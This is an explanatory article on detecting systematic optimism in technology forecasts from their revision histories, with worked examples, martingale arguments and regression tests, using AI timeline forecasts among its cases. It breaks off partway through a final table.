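# Measuring systematic optimism in technology forecasts from their revision histories

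## What a forecast's revision history records

A technology forecast is a prediction of when a machine or capability will arrive or how well it will perform by a given date. Forecasters usually revise their predictions in response to news until the event happens or they stop updating. The dated series of predictions is the forecast's revision history. Once the outcome is known, anyone can compare the series with it and ask whether the forecaster was unlucky or tended to expect progress too soon.

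Economists developed most of the methods for measuring bias from forecast revisions using forecasts of inflation and national income, for which surveys collect new forecasts every month and a statistics office later publishes the actual figure. Records of technology forecasts are sparser and much messier. Before running any statistical test, an analyst has to choose a sign convention, find the original wording and work out what kind of number the forecaster published, and mistakes in these steps can look exactly like bias.

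### A worked record

A hypothetical forecaster predicts in 2020 that a machine will arrive in 2026. In 2024 she moves the date to 2028, in 2027 she moves it to 2030, and the machine arrives in 2031.

| Date of issue | Forecast | Revision | Forecast error | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2026 | – | +5 | 11/6 = 1.83 |
| 2024 | 2028 | +2 | +3 | 7/4 = 1.75 |
| 2027 | 2030 | +2 | +1 | 4/3 = 1.33 |

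A revision is the new forecast minus the previous one, and a forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Her first published projection was five years out. That five is the sum of her two revisions and her last error, 2 + 2 + 1. The sum has to work, because each intermediate date enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus. With F₁ to Fₙ for the successive forecasts and T for the outcome:

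T − F₁ = (F₂ − F₁) + (F₃ − F₂) + … + (Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁) + (T − Fₙ)

Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, apply the same identity to fund managers' forecasts of UK inflation. They count the published inflation figure as the final forecast, so the last error becomes one more revision, and the error in any forecast is the sum of the revisions that follow it.

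The identity holds however good or bad the forecaster is, so it isn't evidence of anything by itself. It splits a miss into the part that the forecaster conceded along the way (four years here) and the part that surprised her at the end (one year). An observer in 2029, when the record was still open, could add up the revisions to +4 but could not know the last term. The revisions become evidence only if we add the idea that a well-informed forecaster's dates should form a martingale, a series whose expected next value equals its present one.

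Forecasts form a revision history only if they all concern the same event. Economists call these fixed-event forecasts. Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013) give the typical case in *Analyzing Fixed-Event Forecast Revisions*, where 24 monthly forecasts of one year's economic growth yield 23 revisions. A survey that asks every month about inflation twelve months ahead yields no revisions, because the target date moves forward each month. The same is true of a survey that asks every year about the chance of some invention "within ten years".

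The slippage ratio is the actual time to the event divided by the time first forecast, which is 11/6, or about 1.8, for the invented record. It equals 1 plus the ratio of the first error to the first lead time, so a five-year miss gives 1.83 on a six-year forecast but 1.125 on a forty-year one. The ratio can mislead at short range, since a three-month job that takes a year has a ratio of 4 though it finishes only nine months late. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* uses a similar measure, a percentage for "optimism bias" that appraisers of public projects add to the estimated duration or capital cost. The invented forecast would have needed 83% added to its duration. The Treasury took its percentages from a study of overruns on past projects.

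### Signs, and the meaning of "optimism"

For dates, a positive error means that the event came later than forecast, so a tendency towards positive errors is optimism. For scores, where higher is better, optimism produces negative errors. If a forecaster predicts that a system will score 60% on a test and it scores 45%, the error is −15 points. For quantities that people want to be low, such as a cost or an error rate, optimism produces positive errors again. Published papers also differ in the order of subtraction. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) notes that econometricians usually take outcome minus forecast, but defines the error as forecast minus outcome.

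A forecast is optimistic here if it predicts an event too early, whether or not anyone wants the event to happen. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the Guardian headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", from an article that the group disputes. If that event does happen later than the expert first expected, his first forecast was optimistic. By the same definition, a forecast that predicts a cure too late is pessimistic, even if the forecaster wants the cure.

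Systematic optimism is also a tendency, which a single event cannot establish. All three of the invented forecasts gave too early a date, but one accident at the factory in 2029 could explain much of each error. Bakhshi and colleagues make the same point about inflation, where one shock just before the outcome can make every forecast of it miss in the same direction.

### Kinds of published number

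A company that promises a product for next year is setting a target. Companies use targets to hurry engineers and reassure investors, and the executive who announces one may privately expect to miss it. Comparing targets with outcomes measures how reliable the promises are. To infer what the company believed, one must also assume that it expected to deliver.

The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027*, is a dated story about the arrival of superhuman AI in the near future, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the scenario's authors says that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to think about even if it is improbable. The scenario's timing was originally based on the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, which is the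 date by which he gave superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving. His median later moved to 2028, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still his modal date, the single most likely one, "and because it would be annoying to change". The same post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. On that reading, things should go slower about four times in five, so a late arrival would not be a sign of bias.

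Detailed stories also predict events too early because the most likely durations of the stages need not add up to the most likely total. Suppose a project has three stages, and each independently takes one year with probability 0.6 or three years with probability 0.4. A writer who picks the likelier outcome at every stage gets a three-year story, but the chance of finishing in three years is 0.6³, or about 22%. The most likely total is five years, and the average is 5.4.

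The mode, median and mean differ when a distribution is skewed, as distributions of arrival dates usually are, because there is a limit to how soon an event can happen but almost none to how late. Suppose that at the start of 2020 the invented forecaster's median was the start of 2026, and that her distribution for the waiting time was lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in its logarithm. Her most likely date was then early 2023, and her mean was spring 2028. All three dates accurately summarize the same belief, though they span five years. If her belief was sound, the event would come after the modal date 79% of the time, after the median half the time and after the mean 34% of the time.

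So the test depends on which statistic the forecaster reports. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, errors should average zero if the forecasts are honestly reported means, and honestly reported medians should be too early as often as too late. Modes have no comparable check, so Dimitriadis and colleagues build an approximate one, which looks at how outcomes cluster in a narrow window around the forecasts. They apply it to nearly 4,000 survey answers about personal income, far more forecasts than any individual technology forecaster has on record. When the forecast is of a date, any chance that the event never happens makes the mean infinite, but the median remains finite as long as that chance is below half.

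Often nobody knows whether a forecaster meant a mean, a median or a mode. The New York Federal Reserve asks people "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?", and Dimitriadis and colleagues found that tests reject the answers as forecasts of the mean or median but not of the mode. If engineers answer journalists the same way, many of the single years they give in interviews are modes, and even an unbiased engineer should expect a run of late arrivals. The choice of statistic could therefore produce the pattern that looks like optimism. Newspapers have also compared an old modal date with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind, as AI Futures Project complains.

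A full distribution removes most of this problem, because an assessor can calculate any statistic from it and see where the outcome fell. On the lognormal curve above, an arrival at the start of 2031 is at about the 78th percentile of the 2020 forecast, which is late but not extreme, despite a slippage ratio of 1.8.

Some forecasts apply only under a condition, such as a particular budget or policy. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives its AI dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". If companies or governments choose to go slower, the condition fails, and strictly the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. Anyone scoring it must therefore judge whether the condition held. The update presents its condition as a clarification, so readers must also decide whether it applied to earlier dates in the series.

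### What to write down

A usable record needs an entry for every forecast, with at least the fields below. The right-hand column shows the values for the invented forecaster's 2024 revision.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | Her own name, not her employer's |
| Date of issue | 14 March 2024 |
| Exact definition of the event | "A machine of this type completes the full test course unaided" |
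| Statistic reported | Median |
| Value and range | 2028; 80% interval from 2025 to 2037 |
| Conditions | Funding continues at its 2024 level |
| Archived copy | Dated capture of the page |
| Change or reaffirmation | Change, from 2026 |
| Stated reason | The prototype failed its first trial |
| Resolution rule | The test centre's published result decides |

AI Futures Project's history of the AGI dates that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had given by January 2026 is unusually candid, but it still has gaps in several of these fields. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work.) The history lists 2070 for Kokotajlo in 2018, but he published no such median. He gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, and the history extrapolates from that single point to "maybe something like 2070". His 2029 for August 2021 is a recollection,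 based on a past-tense sentence about what his median had been. The history also places a bare year at its midpoint, so "around 2030" in November 2025 becomes 2030.5, while "EOY 2029" three months earlier becomes 2030.0. The half-year revision between them comes from this rule and may not reflect any change in his view.

Reaffirmations belong in the record as revisions of zero. Kokotajlo wrote in January 2025 that he still had 2027 as his median, and that is as much a data point as his move to 2028 a month later. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button on that forecasting platform which enters a new dated prediction at the old value. Without something of the sort, an unchanged number may be a settled opinion or a forgotten one. (Forecasts that nobody published or kept are a separate problem.)

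A forecaster may revise a date because of news or to correct a mistake, and readers can't tell which from the numbers alone, so the reasons matter. Lifland attributes his July 2025 move from 2031 to 2033 partly to corrections in his group's model. He writes that he forgets why he made an earlier move, from 2038 to 2035, but guesses that spending time among people with shorter timelines contributed.

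A missing definition of the event does more damage than a gap in any other field. Suppose a surgeon consistently expects the first transplant of a laboratory-grown kidney in 2030 and routine use in hospitals in 2034. In 2024 a journalist asks him when grown kidneys will arrive, and he says 2030, thinking of the first patient. In 2026 another journalist asks the same question, and he says 2034, thinking of routine use. Without the event definitions, the record contains a revision of +4 years even though neither of his forecasts has changed.

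Forecasts of AGI often make it easy to mistake a change in the event being forecast for a revision. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. They note that productivity gains in American factories came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. They also report a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". If a respondent held both views and answered the first question this year and the second next year, their forecast would seem to slip by 69 years.

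Forecasts that use the same label may still define it differently. In a report drafted by language models and checked by the researchers, Sarma and colleagues explain "high-level machine intelligence" in two ways. The summary describes machines that outperform humans at every task, while a later chapter describes machines that match a typical human in most professions. A fixed resolution rule settles which meaning applies, but it can also narrow the target. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms have to narrow "AGI" to something they can verify, which probably makes their forecast dates earlier.

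Kokotajlo's largest late revision is hard to correct for afterwards because both the event being forecast and the method of deriving the median changed. The history lists his median as about 2050 in early 2020, inferred from a 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and as 2030 in November of that year, taken from a direct statement about a "point of no return". This is a revision of −20 years in under twelve months. Much of it may well be a real change of mind, but the surviving quotations are not enough to work out how much.

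## How an unbiased forecaster's dates should move

Suppose an engineer will test a prototype next month. If it passes, her mean date for the finished machine will be 2028, and if it fails, 2036. She thinks the two results are equally likely, so her mean date today has to be 2032, halfway between them. If she publishes 2028 instead, she should expect to postpone it by four years on average after the test, and she could make that correction now.

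The general version of this argument uses the law of iterated expectations: the average of the estimates a person might hold after learning more is the estimate she should hold now. Write T for the arrival date, Iₜ for everything the forecaster knows at time t, and Fₜ for her mean forecast, E[T | Iₜ]. As long as she forgets nothing, next year's information includes this year's, and so

E[Fₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[T | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[T | Iₜ] = Fₜ

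Her mean forecasts therefore form a martingale, and her expected revision is always zero. Because Iₜ includes her past revisions, the next revision averages zero whatever those were. The same is true of her error, because the error in any forecast is the sum of the revisions still to come, including the last one from her final forecast to the actual outcome.

Revisions to an unbiased forecast can be unpredictable even when progress itself is predictable. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) work through a series that tends to return to its average. Successive forecasts of its value on one fixed day form a martingale, even though the series itself does not. Similarly, everyone may know that a machine's test scores will climb every year, while revisions to the forecast of its 2030 score have no predictable direction.

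An unbiased forecaster can revise in the same direction many times in a row. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* says that a rational forecaster's revisions "fluctuate randomly", but this doesn't require equal numbers of ups and downs. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe an election that a candidate will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises a rational observer's belief that he will win, and a gaffe would drop it to zero. If he has a 50% chance of reaching polling day without one, the observer will revise upwards every day in half of all such campaigns.

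### Weak efficiency

The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. In a working paper with the same title, Nordhaus (1985) relates this to stock market efficiency, where a price that everyone expects to rise tomorrow should already have risen today. Outsiders can rarely check full efficiency because they don't know what information a forecaster had. Weak efficiency considers only the information in her own past forecasts. It means that her revisions and errors are uncorrelated with her past revisions, which an analyst can check, usually with a regression, using only the forecasts and the outcome.

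A forecaster can meet this standard while ignoring a good deal of evidence. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) extends the idea from single numbers to whole probability distributions. Under its condition, a forecaster may use only part of the available information, provided each new forecast uses at least the information behind the earlier ones. For example, an engineer who never reads about a rival laboratory can still meet the condition.

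Slow updating is the classic failure. Wilkinson and Ferro give the example of a forecaster who dislikes changing her mind by much, and so always moves halfway from her previous forecast to the best new one. If news justifies a move of four years, she moves two years now, one year at the next revision and half a year at the one after. Anyone who has seen the first revision can predict the direction of the others. But she updates just as slowly on good news as on bad, so her slowness isn't optimism.

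If a forecaster moves her date later by about a year every January, with random variation that is independent from year to year, her revisions are uncorrelated with each other but average +1 year instead of zero. So for detecting optimism, the average revision matters at least as much as the correlation between revisions.

### Why waiting alone pushes dates later

If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited, the mean wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years, so an unbiased forecaster's mean date starts at year 20. If the first year passes without the event, the mean remaining wait is still 20 years, and her mean date moves to year 21. If the event happens in the first year, her date drops from year 20 to year 1.

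| First year | Probability | New mean date | Revision | Probability × revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival | 0.95 | Year 21 | +1 | +0.95 |
| Arrival | 0.05 | Year 1 | −19 | −0.95 |

The average revision is zero, as it should be, but anyone still waiting for the event has only ever seen small revisions to a later date. If many rational forecasters each followed a separate event with a 5% chance of happening each year, about 36% of them (0.95²⁰) would make 20 later revisions in a row, and each year they would correctly say that the event was 20 years away. The old joke that fusion power is "always 20 years away" is not by itself proof of bias. With a 1% chance each year and a mean wait of 100 years, about 82% of forecasters would make 20 later revisions in a row.

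A long enough run does count against the 5%. If the annual chance were 5%, fewer than one forecaster in twenty would see 59 empty years, so after that long it is reasonable to suspect that the chance was lower all along. But this argument only counts against that particular number. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, some process produces it with a probability as close to 1 as you like, because a small chance of a huge move in the other direction can balance any run of revisions. So no single series of mean dates can show that a forecaster is irrational unless we know something about how big the revisions should be.

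How fast the date recedes depends on how the chance of arrival changes during the wait. Alexander Pruss (2023) retells Alan Hájek's story of Cable Guy, who will come between 8 am and 4 pm and is as likely to come in the morning as in the afternoon. If he hasn't come soon after eight, the customer has ruled out a bit of the morning and none of the afternoon, so the afternoon is now more likely. If he is equally likely to come at any moment in those eight hours, then by nine o'clock his mean arrival time has moved from noon to 12.30, half an hour later for an hour's wait. If the hazard (the chance of arrival per unit of time, given that the event hasn't happened yet) is constant, the mean date moves one day later for each day that passes without the event.

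The date can also move faster if the forecaster doesn't know the hazard. Suppose she thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 10%, with a mean wait of 10 years, or 2.5%, with a mean wait of 40. Her mean date is year 25. An empty year is slightly more likely in the slow case, so after one she gives the slow case 52% and the fast case 48%. The mean remaining wait rises to 25.6 years, which moves her date 1.6 years later. After ten empty years it has moved by almost 16. Rare early arrivals still offset these delays exactly. In the first year, there is a 0.9375 probability of no arrival, which moves the date 1.6 years later, and a 0.0625 probability of an arrival, which moves it 24 years earlier, so the expected revision is zero. Someone who saw only the ten empty years would probably conclude that she had been far too optimistic, even though her initial uncertainty was reasonable and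 she updated correctly.

### Why median dates drift

Everything so far has been about mean dates. Most published AI dates are medians, including most of those in AI Futures Project's history of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts, and a series of medians is generally not a martingale.

The calculation is simplest in continuous time. With a constant hazard of λ per year, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after s years is e^(−λs). This falls to one half when s is (ln 2)/λ, so the median wait is about 0.69/λ, against a mean wait of 1/λ. Now consider a short interval dt. With probability 1 − λdt nothing happens, and the median date moves later by dt. With probability λdt the event arrives, and the date moves earlier by the whole median wait. Ignoring terms in dt², the average revision is

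dt − λdt × (ln 2)/λ = (1 − ln 2) dt ≈ 0.31 dt

The hazard cancels out, so an unbiased forecaster's median date moves later by about 0.31 years per year of waiting, averaged over arrival and non-arrival, whether the event is likely within a decade or a century. The yearly example gives nearly the same answer. Its median is year 14, so a year without arrival moves the date 1 year later, and an arrival in the first year moves it 13 years earlier. With a 5% chance of arrival, the average change is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 13 = +0.30 years.

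Other percentiles have their own rates. The table is for a constant hazard with a mean wait of 20 years.

| Date reported | Wait from today | Average drift per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5.8 years | +0.71 |
| Median | 13.9 years | +0.31 |
| Mean | 20 years | 0 |
| 80th percentile | 32.2 years | −0.61 |

The modal date is the extreme case. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year until it occurs, the most likely year is always the next one, because the event can arrive in a later year only if it doesn't arrive before then. A forecaster who correctly reports the mode would therefore answer "next year" every year until the event happened.

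Skewed distributions cause the drift. Cable Guy's arrival time has a symmetric distribution, so its median equals its mean and neither drifts. The revisions and the last error add up to the first error, so an unbiased forecaster's median moves later, from first forecast to last, by an average equal to the gap between the mean and the median of the first distribution. With a mean wait of 20 years, that gap is about 6 years. For the invented forecaster of 2020 it is about 2.3 years, so an unbiased forecaster with the same distribution would be too early by that much on average. The event would come after her date only half the time, but the late misses would be larger than the early ones.

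A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out that the median forecast of the number of months between two AI milestones need not equal the gap between their median dates. The two can differ even if every forecaster is consistent.

### Probability of arrival by a fixed year

An analyst can avoid the median's drift by instead tracking the forecaster's probability that the event will have arrived by the end of some fixed year. Foster and Stine call such a series a threshold martingale. If we score the outcome as 1 when the event has arrived by then and 0 when it hasn't, the probability is the mean of that score, so the law of iterated expectations applies to it directly. This method also works for events that may never happen, for which the mean date is infinite.

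If an event has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it arrives by year 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64.2%. If it doesn't arrive in the first year, 19 chances remain and the probability falls to 62.3%. If it does, the probability rises to 100%. The weighted average of the two cases is 0.95 × 62.3% + 0.05 × 100%, or 64.2%, the same as the original forecast.

The probability of arrival by a fixed year also falls steadily while the event fails to occur. It is 40% after ten years without an arrival, 5% after nineteen and zero after twenty. In a collection of forecasts for events that are all still in the future, almost all the probabilities would fall, and this would look like a whole field losing confidence. The average stays constant only if the analyst also includes the forecasts that ended in an arrival and counts their final jump to 100%. Switching from medians to fixed-year probabilities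 doesn't help if those forecasts are missing.

Another advantage of probabilities over dates is that we know how large their revisions should be. Foster and Stine show that if a fixed-year probability starts at p, its squared revisions, including the last jump to 0 or 1, must add up to p(1 − p) on average. This is the variance of the yes-or-no outcome, and the variances of uncorrelated revisions add up to it. For a starting probability of 64.2%, the total is about 0.23. If a forecaster's totals are well above this across many events, she is changing her mind more than the news justifies. Foster and Stine tested this on predictions of who would win basketball games. Their cruder model gave a five-point lead the same weight in the first quarter as in the last ten seconds, and its probabilities moved far too much.

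The result holds for probabilities but not for every transformation of them. Some forecasters prefer log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* shows that these are generally not martingales. Suppose a forecaster at 80% will move to 90% with probability 2/3 or to 60% with probability 1/3. Her expected probability stays at 80%, but her expected log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.60.

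Many published records don't include a forecaster's probability for the same date at different times. If she moves her median from 2030 to 2032, she has first given a 50% chance that the technology arrives by 2030, and then a 50% chance that it arrives by 2032. We can follow her probability for 2030 only if she publishes it both times or publishes her full distribution. Otherwise someone has to guess the distribution's shape.

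### What the theory assumes, and what to do with a wrong model

The argument applies to a forecaster who keeps the definition of the event fixed, reports honestly and has a correct model of the world. If any of these conditions fails, her revisions can tend in one direction for other reasons.

A changed definition is the simplest case. The surgeon's four-year revision involved no change of belief, so no theorem about beliefs applies to it.

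Honest reporting means publishing one's actual mean, or one's actual probability for the fixed year. A forecaster may have sensible reasons to publish something else. Suppose each year of predicting too late is three times as bad for her as each year of predicting too early, perhaps because her readers need time to prepare. Her best single date is then her 25th percentile, which drifts later by 0.71 years per year under a constant hazard. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) examines how weak efficiency relates to rationality when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. A forecaster may also smooth her revisions because big ones look embarrassing. In both cases the published series has a pattern that her private beliefs don't have.

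Having a correct model is the hardest condition to meet. Augenblick and Rabin explicitly assume that a person's initial belief matches the objective probability. Without that match, a forecaster's revisions still average zero according to her own probabilities, but not in reality. Suppose she believes the annual chance is 5% when it is really 2.5%. An empty year moves her mean date by +1 and an arrival in the first year moves it by −19, as before, but now her average revision is 0.975 × 1 − 0.025 × 19, or +0.5 years. Her beliefs are coherent but too optimistic. Her drift is larger than the 0.31 years of an unbiased forecaster who reports medians, but close enough that an analyst who doesn't know which statistic she reports could easily confuse the two.

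Coherent revisions may also be weak evidence that forecasts are accurate. Wilkinson and Ferro imagine checking a good series of forecasts for one event against the outcome of an unrelated event. Every revision still passes the coherence tests, and only the comparison of the last forecast with the outcome is affected. In another of their examples, a forecaster believes the standard deviation of each future shock is twice its true value. Her mean forecasts are correct and form a martingale, so they pass the tests, but her ranges are twice as wide as they should be.

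A forecaster may discover that her model was wrong. Perhaps the engineer finds that she left out a whole stage of manufacturing, and that the annual chance of success is 2.5% rather than 5%. Her mean remaining wait goes from 20 years to 40, so she should immediately move her date 20 years later. The martingale argument allows this as long as she couldn't have predicted the move, and by assumption she couldn't. She shouldn't move the date five years now and five more in each of the next three years, because she would then be publishing dates she knows are too early. Once she has made the correction, her revisions should average zero again under the new model.

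If she had suspected the missing stage, she should have included it from the start, as the forecaster with two possible hazards did. The same reasoning applies to people who change their minds about the dangers of AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who weren't worried until a new model such as GPT-4 impressed them. He accepts that this makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, but anyone who had expected it should have been worried already.

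A single correction to a model, like Eli Lifland's in July 2025, is no evidence of a tendency, but repeated corrections are harder to explain as surprises. Suppose an engineer has found a forgotten stage in each of her last six projects. She doesn't know what she has forgotten in the seventh, but she has good reason to think there is something, and her mean date should already allow for it. If it doesn't, and the date slips again, her first forecast was optimistic even if she has a good reason for the revision.

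## Tests for optimism, step by step

Suppose the engineer has now forecast when eight unrelated machines would arrive, and all eight have arrived. She updated each forecast after one year and again after two. Every number in this invented record is measured in years from her first forecast for that machine. For example, she first predicted that machine C would take four years, and it took seven.

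| Machine | First forecast | After one year | After two years | Actual | First error | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | +1 | 1.50 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | +3 | 1.75 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | +1 | 1.20 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | +4 | 1.80 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 0.83 |
| G | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | +4 | 1.50 |
| H | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 | +4 | 1.40 |

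### Testing the first forecasts

The best average for slippage ratios is the geometric mean, the exponential of the average logarithm. With it, a project that took twice as long as forecast cancels out one that took half as long. The geometric mean of these eight ratios is 1.33, so a typical machine took a third longer than she first forecast.

A t-test compares the average log ratio with the amount it would vary by chance. The null hypothesis is that the true average is zero.

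t = average ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n) = 0.287 ÷ (0.270 ÷ √8) ≈ 3.0

If the null hypothesis were true, about 2% of samples of eight would give a t-statistic at least this far from zero in either direction (p ≈ 0.02).

The sign test uses only the direction of each miss. She was too early six times, too late once and exactly right once. The tie drops out, and under the null the other seven are like coin tosses. There are 7 ways for exactly one to fall on the early-arrival side and 1 way for none to, and doubling allows for an equally lopsided result the other way:

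p = 2 × (7 + 1)/2⁷ = 0.125

The two tests disagree because her late machines were mostly very late, while the only early one was one year early. The sign test gives machine F's one-year error the same weight as machine E's four-year error. It is also coarse, because seven untied results give p = 0.016 if they all fall on one side and 0.125 if one doesn't, with no possible value in between.

If her dates were medians, the sign test is the right one, because an honest median is too early as often as too late whatever the shape of the distribution. The t-test also needs the logarithms of the waits to be symmetric about the median. They are on a lognormal curve, but with a constant hazard they aren't, and honest medians would then have a geometric mean ratio of 0.81, which looks like pessimism. A t-test on errors in years goes wrong in the opposite direction. Her errors average 2.0 years, with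 p ≈ 0.025, yet honest medians of the same length would be too early by 2.4 years on average under a constant hazard. (She couldn't use this as a defence, since her results are much less scattered than a constant hazard would make them.)

So the sign test alone doesn't establish that the forecaster is optimistic. An analyst who assumes symmetry can also use the sizes of the revisions and get a stronger result, but part of its strength comes from the assumption.

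Dimitriadis and colleagues show how to learn more from the signs of the forecast errors. If the forecasts are true medians, the direction of a miss should be unrelated to anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as how long a wait she was predicting. They warn that the result may depend on which of these facts the analyst tests. It also depends on whether the forecasts are treated as means, medians or modes. In their tests, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of American GDP passed as means but failed as medians and as modes.

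### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fit a straight line to outcomes and forecasts:

actual wait = α + β × forecast wait + residual

The null hypothesis is that both α = 0 and β = 1. A delay of two years on every project would raise α to 2, while a delay of 40% on every project would raise β to 1.4.

For the engineer, α is −0.13 and β is 1.40. Their standard errors are 1.6 and 0.27, so neither is convincingly different from its null value, but the joint test gives p ≈ 0.04. Her outcomes are clearly higher than her forecasts overall, but eight points are too few to tell whether the gap is constant or varies with the forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the average squared error into parts. About 53% of hers comes from average lateness, 13% from the slope, and 34% from scatter that no straight-line correction could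 remove.

They applied the test to American business forecasts for 1953 to 1963 and rejected the joint null in most cases, mainly because of bias. Most of the bias came from underestimating national output and consumption, which counts as pessimism in the sense used here.

Forecasts can fail the joint test without being biased. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) recounts Holden and Peel's argument that α = 0 and β = 1 is a sufficient but not necessary condition for unbiasedness. If a forecaster predicts 2 years for a job that takes 4 and 10 years for one that takes 8, her average error is zero, but her slope is far below 1.

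The regression also assumes that the forecasts are means. Under a constant hazard, correct median forecasts would give α = 0 and β = 1/ln 2, or 1.44, very close to the engineer's line. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) instead fits the line to a chosen quantile of the outcomes, which for median forecasts is the median.

Another difficulty is that a forecast may influence its own outcome. A prediction that a machine will arrive soon may attract funding that speeds its arrival, and a frightening prediction may lead a government to slow development. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a decision-maker who reacts to forecasts in a way the forecaster can't fully predict. In that model, even optimal forecasts are biased, and the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope can take a wide range of values, including negative ones.

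### Testing the revisions

The mean-revision test is a t-test of whether the average revision is zero. Over the first two years, the engineer moved her dates later by 1.25 years on average, which gives t = 2.8 and p ≈ 0.03. But no machine arrived in those two years, so the test covers only the part of the record where waiting alone pushes dates later. Including the difference between the last forecast and the outcome as a final revision solves this. Each machine's revisions then sum to the error in its first forecast, and the test becomes the t-test on errors in years.

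Nordhaus's test of weak efficiency is a regression of each revision on the one before:

second revision = a + b × first revision + residual

The null hypothesis is b = 0. After one year the engineer left four dates unchanged and postponed the other four by a year, so the regression compares the average second revision in these two groups. That average was +0.25 years for the unchanged dates and +1.25 for the postponed ones, so a = 0.25 and b = 1.0. The standard error of b is 0.54, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* recommends pooling events like this because a single event usually has too few revisions for a useful test.

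The test needs no outcomes, so an analyst can run it before the event happens. However, it can't detect a steady drift, which goes into the constant a. Leaving out the constant is worse, because the regression would then treat drift as a link between one revision and the next, and the engineer's b would rise to 1.25.

Economists usually read a positive b as slow updating and a negative b as over-reaction. The published averages that Chang and colleagues collected range from −0.41 for a British institute's forecasts of national output to 0.40 for the American government's forecasts of the corn crop. They show that both readings can be wrong. If each forecast is a fresh guess unrelated to the news, an unusually high guess will probably be followed by a lower one, and b will be −0.5 even though the forecaster has not reacted to anything.

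Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress the error that remains after a revision on the revision itself:

outcome − new forecast = c + k × revision + residual

The null is that c and k are both zero. In the simplest model of slow updating, a forecaster gives weight λ to her old date and 1 − λ to the best date available:

new date = λ × old date + (1 − λ) × best date

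Her revision is then (1 − λ) times the gap between the old date and the best one, and the error she should still expect is λ times that gap. So k = λ/(1 − λ), and c = 0. A positive c means her dates are too early even when she hasn't just moved them, so analysts read the constant as bias and the slope as slow updating.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.23 in professional forecasts of American inflation from 1969 to 2010. That makes λ about 0.55, so the forecasters gave new information less than half the weight they should have. The engineer's slope is 2.5 (standard error 0.54) and her constant is 0.25 (standard error 0.38). Her λ is 0.71, and on this test she looks like a slow updater with little or no bias.

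But her first forecasts were two years too early on average, and slow updating can't explain that, because she had no earlier forecast to update (unless she copied an older one). The constant c doesn't reveal bias that the forecaster is gradually correcting. Suppose all her first dates were too early, by various amounts, and each update removed half of the remaining error. Every revision would equal the error left after it, so the regression would give k = 1 and c = 0, the same result as for an unbiased forecaster who updates slowly. The analyst therefore has to test the first errors separately.

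A single slope may also be too simple. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) finds that forecasters of company revenue under-react to moderate news and over-react to extreme news. It notes that a nonzero slope in one person's forecasts is evidence that the person is not rational, but in a group average it may only mean that people have different information.

The constant can hide opposite biases in the same way. *Testing the Rationality of Japanese GDP Forecasts* (Ashiya, 2003) ran the regression on 596 pairs of growth forecasts by 79 economists. Across all pairs, both coefficients were close to zero. When Ashiya separated upward from downward revisions, he found pessimism in the first group, optimism in the second, and over-reaction in both. The result for downward revisions isn't significant under his more cautious standard errors.

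### One shock and many revisions

Suppose two forecasters both expect a machine in 2040. One gets bad news that should move her date to 2050, and the other gets good news that should move his to 2030. Neither gets any more news, and each year both close 30% of the remaining gap between their current forecast and the date the news supports.

| Year of forecast | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|
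| 2024 (before the news) | 2040.0 | 2040.0 |
| 2025 | 2043.0 | 2037.0 |
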